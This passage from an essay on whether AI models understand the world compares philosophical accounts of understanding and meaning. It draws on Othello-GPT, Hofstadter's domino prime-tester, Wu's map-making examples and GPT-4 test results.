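The later paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) sets conditions for a model to understand a particular case. The model must contain "sound circuitry", internal parts that match the structure of the subject closely enough to give reliable answers. The case must activate this circuitry, the model must apply it correctly, and the circuitry must control the output. The paper uses "depth" for the quality of the circuitry and "hold" for how reliably it controls the output. The Manhattan taxi network's understanding has more depth than hold, because the network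 has a faithful map but sometimes loses track of its position on it.

This definition allows understanding to consist partly of rules of thumb. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is around 92 and another computes the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. The local rules that together track the board in Othello-GPT could count as understanding in the same way.

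The definition seems to imply that a pocket calculator understands addition, since its circuits are sound and always control the answer. Queloz and Beckmann might accept this, because they want the concept mainly to help people decide when to trust a model's output, and people are right to trust calculators. But if a calculator qualifies, a system can have this kind of understanding and still lack everything on Li's list.

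### Why one domino never falls

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that a system could track every state and every rule for how states change and still miss what an explanation provides. They use examples that philosophers and scientists have already analysed instead of defining understanding, and they don't deny that AI models can understand.

Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Each domino springs back up after it falls, so signals can pass through the same part of the computer repeatedly. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips over the first. This sets off tests for one possible divisor after another. A signal travels down the "divisor" row if a test finds a divisor, or down the "prime" row if every test fails.

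A system that tracks the dominoes can be used to answer why a particular domino in the divisor row never falls: none of its neighbours fell, because none of their neighbours knocked them over, and so on back to the start. All of this is true, but Gupta and Pruthi think the real explanation is that 641 is prime. This explanation also covers numbers nobody has tested. The divisor row will stay standing for 643, which is prime, but not for 642, which is even. The same would be true of the corresponding part of a prime-testing computer made of water pipes.

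Gupta and Pruthi make similar points about mathematics and physics. A reader can check every line of a proof without seeing why the lines come in that order. Someone can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits in Niels Bohr's atom without knowing that he proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

One reply is that a world model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can count as a state, no failure of understanding could refute the theory. The theory would also be circular, because it would explain understanding by putting understanding into the states.

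This answer is less convincing when researchers must find the state in a network. Under the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, they must choose a simple class of probes in advance and show that the same kind of probe fails on the input. Suppose a network is trained on recordings of the domino computer. Researchers could probe for whether the input number is prime, compare the result with what the number's last digit reveals, and change the activations to see whether the network predicts a signal in the other row. The network could fail each of these tests, so the claim that it represents primality would be falsifiable.

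But a network that learned only to predict the next domino would probably fail them. Which domino falls next depends on the computer's current state, and the network doesn't need to represent whether 641 is prime until the last test for a divisor has ended, when the dominoes already show the answer. This supports Gupta and Pruthi's view that step-by-step prediction can succeed without the explanation. Representing primality would help the network more if the recordings skipped the tests and went straight from the input row to the result.

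Othello has explanations of this kind too. A disc in a corner can never flip, because an opponent can't place discs on both sides of it, which is one reason good players value corners. A network that predicts random legal moves doesn't need to know that corners are valuable.

### Using a map and making one

Wu assumes that a system's representations have meaning and that the system reasons well with them, then asks which other abilities follow. Wu's main example is a network of six named places, with or without a passage between each pair. There are fifteen possible passages (6 × 5 / 2), so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible maps.

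Two systems store the same accurate map of six places and use the same search method. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about before. They then receive reports about a new environment with the same six place names. The reports state whether a passage connects each of the fifteen pairs of places. One system makes a new map and can find routes on it. The other can't make a new map and keeps using the old one.

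Before the reports arrived, the two systems would have given the same answer to any question about the old map. So even a complete test of how well a system uses its map can't show whether it could make a new one.

Whether a system can learn something new can also depend on how it receives the information. In another of Wu's examples, systems sort devices by features such as whether they have a trigger, a gate or a charge. One system can adopt a new rule when someone states it, but can't infer the rule from labelled examples, even when the examples rule out every alternative. Choosing which examples to examine and remembering the rule later would be separate abilities.

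The interventions on Othello-GPT justify saying that the network has a record of the board and uses it to predict legal moves. The fact that training produced this record is evidence about the training process, which has ended by the time people use the network. The experiments don't show that the trained network could infer the rules of another game, choose informative moves to try, or remember a new game after a reset. Wu therefore accepts Ng's claim if "understanding the world" means using such a record, but thinks the claim needs further evidence if the phrase also implies being able to learn about new worlds.

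Researchers could test whether the network can infer new rules by showing it part of a game in which discs flip only along rows, then checking whether its predictions follow the new rule. The network could adapt even with fixed weights, because its activations change as it processes the game. But all of its training games had the same rules, so learning to infer new ones would have done little to improve its predictions during training.

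None of this shows that a system that can only use a map lacks understanding. Most people learn what a prime number is from someone else, and can understand the idea even if they could never have discovered it. Beckmann and Queloz draw a related distinction between "crystallized" understanding, which a network acquires in training, and "fluid" understanding of a new principle, which it works out afterwards. They credit the modular addition network with crystallized understanding.

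### Meaning without understanding, and the reverse

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, distinguish "instrumental" knowledge (the ability to perform tasks) from "worldly" knowledge, which depends on a model of how things in the world behave. They asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten trials. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly in eight of ten. The two questions describe the same situation, so a system that relied on a model of the objects should have given the same answer to both. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the phrases sounded.

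One pair of questions put to a 2023 model is little evidence about language models in general. Yildirim and Paul also accept that Othello-GPT recovered a world model, but they doubt how far the result extends. The network was trained on a huge number of games from a very small world, and each square had its own token, whereas ordinary text doesn't divide the world so neatly. A detailed world model may also take a lot of computation, so Yildirim and Paul expect models to learn only as much about the world as their most frequent tasks require.

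Translation is their example of a task that may need little knowledge of the world. A program could translate "Anna takes the key" correctly into French without working out that the chest is now empty. On the causal-historical theory, the program's words could still refer to the key. It would then meet one standard for meaning while understanding very little of the situation.

*What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) describes a similar division in people. It proposes that the brain's language system builds only a shallow representation of meaning and must pass information to other systems for deeper understanding. Early models such as GPT-2 resemble the language system working alone. By contrast, *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) treats understanding the world as a prerequisite for understanding language. The two views are compatible if the second is about deep understanding,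 but in that case the second view can't rule out a shallower grasp of meaning.

A model can also explain a term correctly but fail to apply it. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which GPT-4o explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines must rhyme. When it had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third with "soft". It then correctly judged that the two words don't rhyme. On a conceptual-role theory, GPT-4o had much of the meaning of "ABAB" because it drew the right inferences from the term, but it didn't apply this knowledge when it wrote the poem.

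Such theories link meaning and understanding more closely, but they don't equate them. Someone can know what "prime" means and watch the dominoes fall without realising that one row stayed standing because of the number.

The reverse case, understanding without meaning, depends more on the definitions. Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as recovering the speaker's communicative intent, so on their view nobody can understand a sentence without grasping its meaning. Beckmann and Queloz's standard applies to subject matter as well as sentences, and Othello-GPT meets it for the state of the board. But a program generated the network's training games at random, so the transcripts contained no communicative intent, in Bender and Koller's sense, for the network to recover.
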